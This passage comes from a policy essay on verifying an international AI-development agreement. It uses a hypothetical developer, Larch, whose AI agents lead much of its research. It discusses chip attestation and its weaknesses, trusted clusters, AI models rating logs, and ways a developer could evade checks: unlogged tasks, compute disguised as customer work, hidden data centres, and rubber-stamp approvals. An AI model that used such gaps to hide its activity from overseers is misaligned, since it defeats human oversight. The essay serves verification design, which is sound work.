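Trusting the equipment is as hard a problem as it was for plutonium. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chip companies. In 2024, people found 55 weaknesses in the relevant technologies of Intel and AMD. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says an attacker can sometimes work out what a protected chip is doing from its power use or timing. It also says the technology is better suited to limited tasks on a single chip than to verifying the training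 of an entire leading model. That limit would matter less here, because rating 20,000 task records is a much smaller job than training a model.

Many of these chips come from American companies, so a Chinese official might suspect that they contain a backdoor. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative called a trusted cluster. The evidence holder would supply and run the computers, while the developer would control the room around them, search people as they left, watch what the screens showed and block radio signals. The computers could take in large amounts of data but send out only a short result. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips as much, although Larch's logs would now be on machines that it didn't own.

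Somebody also has to choose the AI model that rates the tasks. Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's share of the company's research. If Larch's model did the rating, it might make the same mistakes as the agents whose work it was rating, and Larch would be very unlikely to accept a competitor's model. The evidence holder would probably need several models, and people to check a sample of their ratings, so some people would still read some logs.

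### What the calculation can't show

A correct calculation on incomplete records gives a wrong answer with a valid signature. Suppose that AI really led 8,800 of Larch's 20,000 tasks, but that Larch never logged 5,100 of those 8,800 and so never sent fingerprints for them:

(8,800 − 5,100) ÷ (20,000 − 5,100) = 24.8%

The report would put Larch below 25%. The chip would have worked correctly, and every fingerprint would match its file. If Larch had deleted the logs later, the leftover fingerprints would have revealed the deletion, but tasks that it never logged leave no fingerprints.

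To catch this, someone would have to compare the logs with evidence that Larch did not choose. Computing power is the best candidate. Suppose Larch has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and it declares 61 million hours of work and 5 million of idle time:

72 million − 61 million − 5 million = 6 million chip-hours unaccounted for

This is the AI version of "material unaccounted for". The gap might be measurement error, or it might be more than 8,000 chips working all month on something Larch didn't declare. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle, and inspectors could rerun random parts of the declared work to see whether it produced the declared results.

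Larch could also hide its research agents by labelling their computing as customer work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on the connection between a data centre and the outside world and record the traffic for later checks. Requests from real customers have to come through that connection, so a large "customer" workload with little traffic would look suspicious. The device exists only as an outline design, and traffic alone would not prove that the work was for customers, because Larch's staff might send agents their instructions over the same connection.

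None of this would reveal a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. To find one, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards and using whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. A researcher at Larch would probably notice that a thousand agents were missing from the declaration. She would need a legal right to report this to the evidence holder, and the treaty would have to make that right override her contract with Larch. Even then, she might stay silent if most of her colleagues were involved.

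Complete records may also mislead. A log can show that a person clicked "approve" on an agent's plan, but not whether he read it, so a program that checked only the log would count the task as supervised either way. Chan and colleagues warn that human approval can be perfunctory and that official permissions may differ from what staff really do. An inspector who sat with the team for a week might discover these problems.

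Most of the equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade checks based on chips and sensors until much more research is done, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also finds that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. An evidence holder set up soon would therefore depend mainly on inspectors who read logs and talk to employees. It would learn more of the developers' secrets than a later body with better equipment, so it would need the IAEA's rules for staff from its first day.
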